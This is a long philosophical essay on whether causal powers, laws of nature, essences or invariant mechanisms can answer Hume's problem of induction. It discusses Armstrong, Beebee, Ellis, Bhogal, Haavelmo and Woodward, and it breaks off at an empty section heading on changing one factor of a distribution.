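# Whether Causal Structure Can Justify Inductive Generalisation

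## The question, Hume's argument and the causal terms

An inductive generalisation is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general claim that covers both. In the standard example, from the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), bread of a certain colour and consistency has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them. Everyday life and empirical science rely on inferences like this. None of them is deductively valid, because there is no contradiction in supposing that every loaf so far has nourished people and the next will poison them. The problem of induction is to say what reason, if any, the observed cases give for believing the conclusion.

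Hume stated the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He rarely used the word "induction". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, philosophers began to treat the problem as a distinct one only in the twentieth century, when C. D. Broad called it the skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic.

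One natural answer appeals to causes. Bread has nourished people because something in it nourishes, not by coincidence, and it will go on nourishing them while that process keeps working. Philosophers have developed this answer in terms of laws of nature and causal powers, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed it in terms of mechanisms that stay the same when conditions change. Every version needs three inferences, from an observed regularity to a cause, from the cause to its persistence, and from its persistence to a prediction about unobserved conditions. Hume's argument was about cause and effect from the start, so he would have expected this answer.

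### Hume's argument in steps

The steps below combine Hume's *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* (*Treatise* 1.3.6) with his *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (*Enquiry*, section IV).

1. Every inference to something beyond present perception and memory relies on a relation of cause and effect.
2. People learn what causes what only from experience, by finding that things of one kind have always gone together with things of another. Hume's name for this pattern is constant conjunction.
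3. That experience supports a conclusion about a new case only if unobserved cases resemble observed ones in the relevant respects. This assumption is the uniformity principle.
4. An argument for the uniformity principle would have to be either demonstrative, so that denying its conclusion is a contradiction, or probable, which in Hume's usage means that it draws on experience.
5. No demonstrative argument will do, because anyone can conceive without contradiction that the course of nature changes.
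6. No probable argument will do, because by steps 1 to 3 every probable argument already assumes the uniformity principle.
7. So no argument establishes the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.

Step 1 is more plausible than it first sounds because Hume counts so much as causal. Someone who believes that a friend is in France will cite a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there. In both cases the evidence is an effect of the thing inferred. When neither fact causes the other, as with the heat and light of a fire, Hume bases the inference on their common cause. A modern statistician would likewise attribute a falling barometer and a coming storm to a common cause.

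Hume supports step 2 with thought experiments. Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have told from water's fluidity and transparency that it would suffocate him. Nobody would guess that two smooth slabs of marble resist a direct pull but slide apart sideways with little force. Most people think they could have predicted the result of a billiard-ball collision without having seen one, which Hume attributes to familiarity. Before any experience of collisions, it is just as conceivable that both balls stop dead or that the first bounces straight back. Because an effect is a different event from its cause, examining the cause alone will not reveal it.

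The uniformity principle needs more careful wording than Hume gives it in the *Treatise*, where he states it as the claim that the course of nature continues "always uniformly the same". Taken literally, that is false, and he knew it. In the *Enquiry* he remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet no one expects all of them to taste the same. Step 3 therefore depends mostly on the words "in the relevant respects". These words also explain much of the appeal of causal answers, because to explain why the flour in a loaf matters more than the colour of its crust, people will describe what the flour does.

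Many valid arguments end in a prediction, and steps 5 and 6 do not deny this. Speaks (2006), in *Hume and the classical problem of induction*, makes the sunrise inference valid by adding a premise: the sun has risen every day, nature is uniform, so the sun will rise tomorrow. The difficulty then lies entirely in the new premise, because the sceptic will ask how anyone knows it. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* takes "demonstrative" to mean a priori (making no appeal to observation) and "probable" to mean empirical, rather than deductive and inductive.

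Dropping the uniformity principle and arguing directly for the particular prediction does not avoid the dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the next piece of bread could fail to nourish without contradiction, so a demonstration is impossible, and an empirical argument may still be circular even if no single principle underlies all induction.

Hume's conceivability test shows that no a priori argument can make it certain that the next loaf will nourish, but it leaves open whether one could make it likely. Some philosophers have tried to answer him with such an argument. They need to do more than declare that a long run of nourishing loaves is a good reason to expect another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Barry Stroud, replies on Hume's behalf that any defence of that declaration would assume what is in dispute.

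### Where causal knowledge comes from

Hume's argument creates a problem for anyone who wants causes to support induction. People observe the loaves they have eaten and the effects that followed, but they do not perceive, in addition, that bread nourishes. By step 2, they infer this by generalising over loaves, and the generalisation already covers the next one. Anyone who gives "bread nourishes" as the reason for expecting the next loaf to nourish is supporting one instance with a generalisation that was itself supported by the other instances. The deduction is valid, but an inductive sceptic, who accepts no inductive inference without a reason that does not already presuppose one, has no reason to trust the generalisation more than the step that produced it.

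As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hume thought that even a careful experiment relies on induction. He admits elsewhere in the *Treatise* that one trial can be enough to reveal a cause, without a long run of conjunctions, if the experimenter has carefully removed everything irrelevant. But the experimenter generalises from that trial with the help of a broader principle, that like objects in like circumstances always produce like effects, and Hume credits that principle with "millions" of experiments in its favour. A careful experiment therefore depends less on repetitions of its own result and more on this principle of uniformity. The same is true of a modern randomised trial. It can give excellent evidence that a drug helped the patients who took part, but it is a further claim that the drug will help next year's patients.

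The causal answer is in fact older than Hume. In 1670 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked what entitles anyone to say that all fires burn, given that no one has examined all fires. He replied that induction needs the support of a principle, namely that like causes always have like effects. He also saw that the principle could not itself come from induction, since it would then need a further principle behind it, and so on without end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with probably the first explicit statement of that regress. Leibniz stopped it by letting reason supply the principle. If step 5 is sound, reason cannot: a world in which the same observable cause begins to have a different effect is perfectly conceivable. (Hume has a separate reply to anyone who builds the effect into the cause by speaking of powers.)

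All of this is compatible with causes being real and sustaining regularities. Something in the flour may well be why every loaf so far has nourished. But a cause can explain a regularity even when our evidence for the cause comes from that same regularity. The sceptic has asked about evidence, so the causal claim does not answer the question.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* reports a disagreement about how much the problem of induction depends on Hume's thin view of causation, on which constant conjunction is all that anyone observes of a cause in the world. D. M. Armstrong argued that inductive scepticism is inevitable if laws of nature are nothing but Humean uniformities, which leaves open that a richer view of laws might avoid it. Peter Millican holds that the problem can be formulated to challenge most richer theories of causation too. Millican seems to be right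 on the narrow matter of evidence, because even if a cause is more than a regularity, people still have to learn about it from cases.

### What Hume thought he had shown

Scholars disagree about how to interpret step 7. The traditional reading is that induction has no justification. In a public debate, *Reason, Induction and Causation in Hume's Philosophy*, Garrett and Millican (2011) set out two rival accounts. For Don Garrett, "reason" in Hume is just the faculty of making inferences, and the conclusion belongs to cognitive psychology. Custom, or habit, rather than any piece of reasoning, causes the mind to pass from past conjunctions to a new case. Whether one ought to believe the result is a separate matter. Millican takes "reason" to be the whole faculty for telling truth from falsehood. He objects that a purely psychological thesis would require Hume to rule out bad arguments, too,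 as the source of the belief in uniformity, which Hume never tries to do. Garrett answers that bad probable arguments presuppose uniformity just as good ones do. Other readings lie in between. Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg think that Hume meant only to refute rationalists who wanted inductive arguments to be demonstrative. *Normativity and probable reasoning* classifies Louis Loeb's Hume as a non-sceptical externalist, roughly someone for whom a belief can be justified even if the believer is unable to state the justification. The *Treatise* and the *Enquiry* may also differ. Millican (2025), in *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, observes that Hume never describes his treatment of induction in the *Treatise* as sceptical, whereas in section 12 of the *Enquiry* he explicitly attributes the argument to a sceptic.

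The dispute over how to read Hume matters less to the question about causes than the size of the literature suggests. Garrett grants that, even on his reading, Hume has shown that no reasoning can support a belief in uniformity without already presupposing uniformity. The readings leave open whether induction might deserve trust on some other ground. Hume went on trusting it. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he writes in the *Enquiry*, adding that as a philosopher he wants to learn the foundation of the inference.

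### Two kinds of justification

A *non-circular justification* is a reason for trusting induction that the inductive sceptic could accept. A *conditional justification* is a reason for one inductive conclusion that openly relies on another inductive premise. Causal structure might well supply conditional justifications without supplying a non-circular one, so the two kinds need to be considered separately.

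A physiologist can explain why bread nourishes. Digestion breaks its starch down into sugars, which the body uses for energy. The physiologist can then argue that the next loaf will nourish because it contains starch and the eater's gut works. The sceptic objects that this doesn't justify the prediction, because it assumes that guts will go on digesting starch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on induction describes the exchange in general terms. The defender of induction introduces a contingent assumption, such as that universal regularities govern the world, and the sceptic replies that only more induction could establish it.

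By contrast, someone who already grants that digestion will work tomorrow as it does today can learn a lot from the explanation. They know to consider the starch rather than the colour of the crust, and they can anticipate failures, such as a loaf bulked out with sawdust or an eater who cannot digest starch. Hume asks who could give the ultimate reason why bread is proper food for a man and not for a lion. Nobody can give it even now, but a partial reason, in terms of what different animals can digest, is enough to improve predictions about which animals will thrive on bread. Hume allowed for this kind of progress. He thought that science can trace many particular effects back to a few general causes, and that it fails only when it looks for the causes of those.

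A conditional justification can also be worthless. "This bread will nourish because it has a nourishing nature" adds an inductive premise of sorts, but the only support for that premise is what already supported the conclusion. The starch explanation is better because evidence from other foods and from the study of digestion supports its premise, and because tests could show the premise to be false. How much a causal premise adds is therefore a matter of degree and has to be argued case by case.

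The distinction is easy to lose because the inductive premise often goes unstated. An argument that opens with "since the mechanism is stable" usually relies on past observations of that stability, though it can look as if it derives a prediction from structure alone.

### The causal terms

Modern work on causation has a vocabulary for saying what stays the same and what changes. A small diagram is enough to introduce it:

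smoking → tar → cancer

In this example, how much a person smokes affects how much tar collects in the lungs, and tar affects whether the person develops lung cancer. Smoking affects cancer only through tar. The real biology is more complicated, and the numbers below are invented.

A **mechanism** is the process by which a variable gets its value from its direct causes, written as a function plus noise. The diagram has one for tar and one for cancer:

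tar = *f*(smoking, noise)

cancer = *g*(tar, other noise)

"Noise" stands for everything else that makes a difference, such as how deeply someone inhales. For simplicity, suppose that the two noise terms are independent of each other and of how much people smoke. Suppose also that 80% of smokers and no non-smokers have tar deposits, and that 10% of people with deposits and 1% of people without them develop cancer.

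An **intervention** is a change that sets one variable, or replaces its mechanism, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. A tobacco tax that cuts the share of smokers from 30% to 10% is an intervention on smoking. A cigarette filter that halves the share of smokers with tar deposits is also an intervention, because it replaces the mechanism by which smoking deposits tar. Selecting people with clean lungs for a study is not an intervention, because it changes who is in the sample without changing anyone's lungs.

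An **environment** is a setting (a place, period, population or experimental condition) with its own probability distribution over the same variables. A probability distribution gives the chance of each combination of values. One town before the tax, after the tax, and with filters in place of the tax makes three environments:

| | Before | After the tax | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers in the population | 30% | 10% | 30% |
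| Cancer rate, whole population | 3.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Cancer rate among smokers | 8.2% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| Cancer rate among people with tar deposits | 10% | 10% | 10% |

**Invariance** means that a stated relation, usually a conditional distribution, is the same across a stated set of environments. A conditional distribution gives the chances for one variable when the value of another is known, as in the last two rows of the table. The cancer rate among people with tar deposits is invariant across all three environments. The rate among smokers is invariant if the set contains only the town before and after the tax, but not if it also includes the filters. A claim of invariance is therefore incomplete unless it names the environments.

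Hume's question applies to the bottom row. The figure is 10% in three environments, and the claim that it would be 10% in a fourth is an inductive generalisation. A drug that protected tar-damaged lungs would change the mechanism for cancer and therefore the figure. Knowing the arrows helps a great deal in identifying which changes would alter the 10%, but it does not establish that no such change will occur.

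The **support** of a distribution is the set of input values that it can produce. If smoking is measured in cigarettes a day and nobody in the town could get more than forty, then sixty lies outside the support, and no amount of data from the town will include it. A prediction for someone who smokes sixty a day has to extend the function *f* past every point where anyone has checked it. By contrast, if no one in a survey happened to smoke thirty-five a day, a larger survey would probably fill that gap.

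Much of statistics and machine learning starts from the assumption that cases are **independent draws from one distribution**. Given that distribution, the outcome of one case carries no information about the outcome of another. Residents picked at random from the town in a single year come close to this. Two people who share a smoky house violate independence, and a resident from before the tax and one from after it come from different distributions. Mathematicians can prove that, where the assumption holds, a large enough sample is very likely to be a good guide to further draws. This does not solve Hume's problem, because the assumption that the next case comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones is itself a uniformity principle, stated in terms of probability. Invariance is usually a weaker assumption. It allows the distribution to change as taxes and filters are introduced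 or removed, provided that one stated relation stays the same, but it is still a claim about cases nobody has observed.

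## Whether causal powers or laws of nature justify expecting regularities to continue

In the example of smoking and tar, one could answer Hume by saying that tar has the power to cause cancer, or that a law of nature connects the two. Powers and laws seem unlikely to disappear suddenly. If so, anyone who finds the power or law behind a regularity has a better reason to expect it to continue than a list of past cases provides.

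### Hume's reply about powers

Hume considered the appeal to causal powers in the *Treatise*, immediately after his main argument. His opponent would argue, for example, that bread could not have nourished anyone without a power to nourish, and that this power necessarily produces its effect. Past nourishment therefore implies the power, which implies that the next loaf will nourish too.

Hume sets aside his objections to the idea of a power here because he does not want one part of his system to rest on another. He grants for the moment that producing an effect even once implies a power, and that the power has a real connection with the effect. People who reject everything else he says about causation can therefore still use his reply.

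Hume argues in section VII of the *Enquiry* that the senses don't detect powers as they detect colour or texture, because if they did, people could predict effects without experience. According to section V, even someone who has seen two things go together for years, and infers one from the other, hasn't learned anything about the "secret power" that links them. So people have only a new loaf's colour and texture to go on, and Hume asks why they should presume that the power is there as well.

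Past experience shows at most that a particular loaf had the power to nourish when it nourished someone. To predict anything from this, we have to assume either that the same object keeps its power (the half-loaf left over from breakfast will still nourish at supper) or that a different object with the same look and feel has a similar power. Hume thinks the second assumption is even harder to support. An opponent may reply that experience has shown that powers are stable and that similar-looking things have similar powers. Hume then asks why that experience should be a guide to anything beyond the cases it contains, and every answer that appeals to experience raises the same question. In section IV of the *Enquiry* he adds that the secret nature of things might change while they look the same.

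"Cause" can be used in a weak or a strong sense. Suppose a baker says she has found what makes bread nourish. If she means only that each loaf had a certain power when somebody ate it, she may well be right, but nothing follows about tomorrow's loaves. If she means that things of this sort have the power at all times, it follows that the next loaf will nourish. But her evidence covers only the loaves eaten so far, so her claim to have found such a power already relies on the induction it was supposed to support. A better definition of "cause" would not solve this problem, because anything she added to it in order to deduce more about the future would also have to be established by her evidence.

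In the Second Analogy, a chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant answered Hume by arguing that every event has a cause, and that this is a precondition of experience rather than something people learn from it. This principle alone does not guarantee that regularities will continue, because if bread nourished on Monday and poisoned on Tuesday, both events could still have causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality* describes how Lewis White Beck distinguished the principle that every event has some cause from the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. On Beck's reading, Kant meant to prove only the first and did not seriously disagree with Hume about particular causal laws. Michael Friedman, by contrast, reads the Second Analogy as an answer to the problem of induction. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, causation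 and laws of nature*, denies that Kant would have seen any substantive difference between every event's having some cause and every event's following a universal causal law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality*, there is no consensus on what Kant's response was, let alone on whether it succeeds. Even if the effect of the next loaf must follow some universal law, "bread nourishes" may not be that law, but only a pattern that holds under conditions every loaf so far happens to have met.

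### From observed cases to a law

The dilemma about the baker rests on the assumption that we can get from past loaves to a standing power only by generalising. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong offered another way in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983). He proposed that people reach laws by inference to the best explanation, accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than any alternative.

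Armstrong's account of laws uses universals, which are properties understood as single things that many objects share. The conductivity of one copper wire is the same universal as the conductivity of another. Let F be the property of being copper and G the property of conducting electricity. He holds that it is a law that Fs are Gs if a relation N holds between F and G, written N(F, G), so that being F necessitates being G. The relation is contingent, meaning that F and G could have existed without it, but wherever it holds, anything that is F must be G.

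Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, divides the resulting account of induction into two steps:

1. All observed Fs have been Gs. The best explanation is that it is a law that Fs are Gs. So it is a law.
2. If it is a law that Fs are Gs, then all Fs are Gs, including the unobserved ones.

Step 2 is a deduction, so the argument depends on step 1. Armstrong argued that a regularity theorist, for whom a law is just a pattern in what happens, cannot take step 1. In the simplest version of that theory, "it is a law that Fs are Gs" means only "all Fs are Gs", which is equivalent to "all observed Fs are Gs, and all unobserved Fs are Gs". The first half is the fact to be explained, and nothing explains itself. The second half doesn't explain it either, because the fact that untested wire conducts is not why the tested wire conducted. The regularity theorist therefore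 has no explanation to infer, whereas N(F, G) is something more than the pattern.

Armstrong's argument is stronger against the simplest regularity theory than against later versions, which hold that laws are the generalisations that best systematise everything that happens. Regularity theorists can also give ordinary scientific explanations. As Beebee points out, a good explanation of why emus don't fly will mention aerodynamics and the wings that a bird of that weight would need. This explanation fits the regularity into a more general one without needing a relation of necessity between universals. If Armstrong has an advantage, it is with fundamental regularities, which no more general regularity explains.

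John Foster gave a similar argument at about the same time, with gravity as his example. All bodies so far have behaved gravitationally. The best explanation is that they do so by natural necessity, which entails that they always will. Foster said explicitly that this kind of reasoning differs from extrapolation. He later came to think that neither Armstrong's account of laws nor the main alternative was viable, and that laws express the intentions of a divine lawgiver.

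That alternative is Brian Ellis's scientific essentialism. A natural kind, such as electron or water, has an essence, which for Ellis includes dispositions to behave in certain ways. Electrons repel each other because that is part of what it is to be an electron, so they do it in every possible world that contains electrons. Someone with good reason to believe that a thing belongs to a kind, and that the kind has a certain nature, has good reason to expect that nature in every member. Essences limit what could happen. If events are instead "loose and separate", as Hume believed, Ellis thought that anything could happen and that the problem of induction is probably insoluble.

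### "Necessarily connected so far"

Beebee concedes a good deal to Armstrong. She allows inference to the best explanation, which many sceptics would not. She also allows that necessary connections are the best explanation of a regularity that runs through all of space and time. Her objection is that nobody has yet observed a regularity like that. What Armstrong has to explain in step 1 is only that the Fs observed so far have been Gs, and for this there are two candidates:

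(So far) F and G have been necessarily connected so far.

(Timeless) F and G are necessarily connected at all times.

The so-far explanation makes no prediction about the future, so it would be true whether or not the connection later broke. It accounts for every observed F but does not entail that the next F will be a G.

The best explanation of two facts together need not be the best explanation of one of them. If the lights are out in a house and in the rest of the street, a fault at the substation is probably to blame. If all one knows is that the lights are out in the house, a blown fuse explains it just as well. Similarly, a timeless law may be the best explanation of all Fs, past and future, being Gs, but no better than the so-far explanation when the evidence is past Fs alone. If the two are equally good, Armstrong's first step takes him only to the so-far explanation. To get from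 there to a timeless law, he would need an inductive inference, which the two steps were meant to replace.

Armstrong's defenders have to show that the timeless explanation is better, or that it is the only one available. Armstrong himself held that a universal is the same thing in all its instances, so two universals cannot stand in a relation at one time and not at another. This would make temporary necessity incoherent. Beebee replies by appealing to Armstrong's own premise that N is contingent. F and G would have been the same universals even if N had never joined them, so their natures do not hold them together. She imagines God gluing F to G at the beginning of time and removing the glue after a few billion years.

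Beebee is willing to give up the word "necessity" for a bond that can lapse. She defines a relation that guarantees that Fs are Gs until a certain date and guarantees nothing afterwards, and no observation before that date could distinguish it from N. Armstrong's own theory also allows temporary laws, since he accepted that there could be "cosmic epochs" with different laws. He also distinguished "iron" laws, which have no exceptions, from "oaken" laws, which hold unless some further factor interferes. Beebee sees no reason that would satisfy a sceptic why the arrival of a date could not be such a factor. She seems to me clearly right, for the same reason that the baker failed: if only a bond that never lapses counts as necessary, it takes more to know that a bond is necessary.

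A defender who drops the charge of incoherence can appeal to simplicity instead. A law that lapses needs an end date, and any date looks arbitrary, whereas the timeless hypothesis has no such adjustable parameter. Beebee replies that the so-far explanation has none either, because it names no date, and she considers the two tied. A critic might complain that the so-far explanation merely hides the parameter. She answers with an example from football, in which Liverpool have been failing to score against weak teams because their striker Torres is injured. This explanation leaves open whether he will be back next week, next month or never, but that doesn't make it worse, because nobody asked when the team would improve.

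The simplicity reply has more to it than this example suggests, because people normally use inference to the best explanation to choose between hypotheses that exclude each other, and the so-far explanation doesn't exclude the timeless one. The timeless hypothesis competes with hypotheses on which the connection lapses at some particular time, and it is simpler than any of those. But a hypothesis can be more probable than each of its rivals and still be improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the timeless hypothesis a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among a thousand rivals, on which the connection lapses after one year, two years, and so on up to a thousand. The timeless hypothesis is then over a hundred times as probable as any single rival, yet the odds are nine to one against it. Five hundred years without a lapse would eliminate half of the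 rivals but raise the timeless hypothesis's probability only to about 18%.

On the same numbers, the chance that the connection would last one more year would by then be over 99.8%. So this person could confidently expect the next F to be a G while doubting that the law is timeless. Their confidence comes from how they assigned their initial probabilities, and an inductive sceptic will ask what justified that assignment. Adding necessity to the hypotheses does not answer the question, because the calculation would be the same for hypotheses about plain regularities.

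Foster objects that a temporary law would be "inherently more puzzling" than a permanent one, because there seems to be no reason why one moment should have a special place in the structure of the universe. Beebee again replies that the so-far explanation does not claim that there is such a moment. She also asks why a permanent law should be any less puzzling. A law that stopped would surprise people because they expect regularities to continue, but the sceptic questions whether they are entitled to that expectation.

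The timeless explanation has the advantage of making predictions, and scientists rightly count predictive power in favour of a theory. Beebee has two answers. The first is that prediction is part of the point of science but not of metaphysics, so a virtue in scientific theories need not be one in metaphysical theories. This is less convincing, because Armstrong introduced his metaphysical hypothesis precisely to support predictions about copper and the like. Her second answer is better. The sceptic doubts that anyone has grounds for believing a hypothesis about unobserved cases, so anyone who counts a hypothesis's coverage of those cases in its favour is assuming that the sceptic is wrong.

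Eduardo Castro has defended Armstrong against Beebee. He argues that timeless necessity unifies what would otherwise be a separate time-limited explanation for each moment, and that it leads to "all Fs are Gs" without an extra inductive step. The claim about unification depends on how the rival explanation is stated. Stathis Psillos has proposed that the best explanation of observed regularities is a necessity with a "best before" date. *Best Before Date Necessity*, a reply to Psillos, describes his proposal as one on which necessary connections may break down and are not timeless by default. That is a single hypothesis about necessity, however much time passes. The extra inductive step is unnecessary only for someone who has already chosen the timeless explanation, and Beebee asked why anyone should choose it.

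### Whether essences do better

Ellis seems to avoid this objection. On his view, electrons repel each other by nature, so a particle that stopped repelling electrons would not be an electron. There is therefore no separate connection between being an electron and repelling electrons that God could remove.

Beebee's reply depends on how people pick out the things they make predictions about. Suppose they go by appearance, and all the white, salty-tasting crystals from a salt cellar have dissolved in water. The best explanation is that they were sodium chloride, which dissolves by its nature. This could mean that the observed crystals were sodium chloride, or that all crystals with that appearance are. The narrower claim explains the observations just as well, but it doesn't settle whether tomorrow's crystals will dissolve. This doubt requires no strange metaphysics, because different kinds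 can look alike. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are different minerals that both pass for jade.

The sceptic can extend the doubt to everything at once. Ellis holds that kinds cannot change their essences, but this doesn't guarantee that the world will keep containing the same kinds. The fundamental particles might start to behave in completely different ways. On his view, there would then be no more electrons, and something else would be in their place. Some essentialists would go further than Ellis and say that each particle belongs to its kind essentially, so it could not survive the change. In that case, Beebee says, the old particles would cease to exist and new ones would replace them, much as a corpse replaces a person who dies. Either way, the regularities people rely on would end without any kind changing its nature.

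Suppose instead that people pick things out by kind, so that nothing counts as an electron unless it has the electron's essence. Then they know that every electron, past or future, repels other electrons. But they do not know that there will be any more electrons. If they encountered a particle tomorrow, they would still have to find out whether it was an electron or what Beebee calls a "schmelectron", a previously unknown particle that behaves differently.

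Hume had already made both parts of this reply. Even if a power is inseparable from the thing that has it, people have to judge by appearances whether the thing is present, and they need induction to connect the appearance with the power. Laboratory tests don't remove the need for induction, because a chemist can tell jadeite from nephrite only by relying on how each has responded to tests so far.

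Ellis thought that scientists know how to handle doubts about which kinds there are and what powers they have. He was right about the doubts that scientists actually have. A chemist can find out whether a white powder is salt, assuming that salt will react as it always has. If she also assumes that the powder belongs to a kind whose members share their chemical properties, she can learn from one sample what would otherwise take many. This justification is useful, but it depends on assumptions that the sceptic doubts.

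### Whether Humeans are worse placed

In modern metaphysics, Humeans deny that there are necessary connections between distinct things. They think the world consists of separate events, and that laws are patterns in those events. Beebee concludes that Humeans and their opponents are equally placed to justify induction. She considers the suggestion that Armstrong and Ellis wanted to show only that people who believe in timeless necessity have a basis for induction, while Humeans have none. She calls this a double standard, because Humeans typically believe that nature is regular at all times, and this belief, if true, guarantees as much about the next case as a timeless law would. If the realist about laws objects that the Humean has no grounds for this belief, the Humean can make the same objection to the realist's belief in timeless necessity.

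In *Induction and the Glue of the World*, Bhogal accepts for the sake of argument that Beebee has defeated Armstrong's attempt to convince the sceptic. But one might also want a theory to be coherent, to appeal to its own adherents, and to imply that people can have inductive knowledge. Bhogal argues that the anti-Humean, unlike the Humean, succeeds at this less demanding task.

His argument starts from a connection between induction and explanation. Suppose everyone in a medical sample who has a certain gene also has anaemia. If the researchers have good reason to think this is a fluke, they shouldn't expect to find the same correlation outside the sample. Between 2000 and 2009, cheese consumption in the United States closely tracked the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets, but no one should have used one to forecast the other. Galen Strawson described a computer screen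 on which a randomising device sets the colour of every pixel ten times a second. By luck, it shows a woman walking into a house and putting a kettle on. A viewer who knows how the screen works should expect to see random coloured dots next rather than the kettle boiling.

Humeans think that nothing explains the mosaic as a whole, but they may still be justified in expecting some patterns in it to continue. As Bhogal notes, they can explain small patterns by fitting them into larger ones. If someone has seen twenty black ravens and predicts that the next five will be black, the larger pattern that all ravens are black might explain the pattern of twenty-five black ravens.

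So Bhogal directs his argument at the largest patterns, which do not fit into anything larger. In outline:

1. If a person thinks that nothing would explain an extended pattern, even if it held, they should not expect the observed pattern to extend that far, unless they have special information that it will.
2. Humeans think that nothing would explain the most general regularities in the world, whatever they turn out to be.
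3. Humeans have no such special information.
4. So Humeans should not expect observed regularities to extend to the most general regularities in the world.

"Special information" covers odd cases, such as a trustworthy oracle who reveals that a fluke will continue. The first premise concerns how widely an explanation applies. If biased sampling produced the correlation between the gene and anaemia, the bias explains the correlation, but that explanation doesn't apply to anyone outside the sample.

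If the argument works, a Humean may predict the colour of the next few ravens but may not infer that energy is conserved in all interactions from its conservation in every observed one. Bhogal thinks this would undermine fundamental science, and that Humeans could not accept it because they want to respect scientific practice. Armstrong can say that an unchanging law explains the whole pattern. A sceptic may doubt this explanation, but it is consistent with the rest of Armstrong's view.

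A Humean could try to use the first premise against Armstrong. If N could hold between F and G today but not tomorrow, then its holding every day looks like another pattern, and we can ask what explains it. Armstrong would probably answer that the law is a single timeless fact, not a succession of daily ones. That answer is coherent, but Beebee said the evidence does not favour it. Bhogal allows that someone might find an internal problem for anti-Humeans, for instance by showing that scientists take changing laws seriously. The physicist Paul Dirac suggested in 1937 that the fundamental constants might change, but Bhogal thinks such suggestions are too rare to be much of a problem for anti-Humeans.

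Foster gave a different, probabilistic argument against Humeans. Most possible mosaics that agree with the past are chaotic from now on, so a Humean should expect chaos. Bhogal puts little weight on this argument, because a Humean can answer that most possible laws that agree with the past would also produce a chaotic-looking future. An anti-Humean who wants to discount those laws needs a reason to prefer simple ones.

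Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, defends an anti-Humean view on which laws are fundamental facts that constrain what can happen, but he accepts that this view does not itself supply such a reason. Many candidate laws can fit the same data, so both Humeans and non-Humeans have to supplement their accounts of what laws are with principles about what to believe, such as a preference for simple laws. Bhogal, himself a Humean, hopes to answer his own argument with a principle of this sort. He suggests that the most general regularities have a special status that exempts them from the argument's first premise, but he admits that he has not yet made the case for this.

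## How a stable mechanism supports prediction in a new environment

An inductive sceptic can doubt that any power or law will last. Economists and statisticians usually assume that some processes will last, and ask which relations in their data would hold if conditions changed. This question matters even to people who accept induction, because a relation can fit every past observation and still fail as soon as someone acts on it.

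### Autonomous relations

The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the question its classic treatment in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests yield an accurate formula for the car's top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal, which is enough for driving at a chosen speed. But the formula holds only while every part of the car stays the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, still describe some parts of the car however the others change. Haavelmo calls such relations highly autonomous, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The larger the class of possible structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived by combining several others can never be more autonomous than the ones it came from.

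Haavelmo's economic example starts from a simplified version of Knut Wicksell's theory of interest. Prices rise when banks lend more than people save. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so it slows the rise in prices. Suppose that, to protect their liquidity, the banks keep raising the rate while lending exceeds saving, and lower it when saving exceeds lending. In the records, interest rates and prices will then rise and fall together. An economist who had only the records might advise the banks to cut the rate to bring prices down, but the cut would push prices up. The correlation was real, but it depended on the banks' policy, which the economist advised them to change.

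Nobody can tell how autonomous an equation is from its form alone. Haavelmo shows that equations of the same form can be autonomous in one model and useless for policy in another. He knew of no formal method for telling the two cases apart, and called the construction of autonomous relations "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

He also separates autonomy from persistence. Autonomy concerns hypothetical changes, whereas how long a relation lasts depends on which changes actually occur. The pedal formula could hold for years if nobody touches the engine, while a far more autonomous relation could fail tomorrow if the one change that would break it occurs.

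### Invariance under intervention

James Woodward built a theory of explanation on the same idea. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold under some class of interventions on the conditions it mentions, and correctly predicts what would happen under them. Coulomb's law passes this test for a charged wire, because it still gives the electric field after a physicist adds charge to the wire or bends it into a circle. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails, because putting a penny into the pocket does not turn it into a dime. The generalisation would survive a change in the weather, but that is not an intervention on the conditions it mentions.

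An invariant generalisation need not be a law of nature. Woodward thinks the social and behavioural sciences contain many relations that hold under a limited range of interventions, but few that deserve to count as laws. This makes his theory more useful for prediction than Armstrong's and Ellis's accounts of laws, since someone predicting how a crop will respond to fertiliser needs a relation to hold only for ordinary doses, not everywhere and always.

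*Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out conditions for an intervention on X that is meant to reveal whether X causes Y. The intervention must fix the value of X completely. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Y's other causes must keep their values, apart from any that lie on the path through X. Giving patients a pill is a deliberate change, but it can break the second condition, because it raises their hopes as well as the level of the drug in their blood, and the hopes may help them recover.

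These conditions are themselves causal. Woodward accepts this and says that we must assume some causal claims to test others. He denies that this is viciously circular, because an experimenter can know that a coin toss decided who received the drug without knowing whether the drug works. He seems right, and his point is enough for a conditional justification, though it would not satisfy an inductive sceptic.

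### Changing one factor of a distribution

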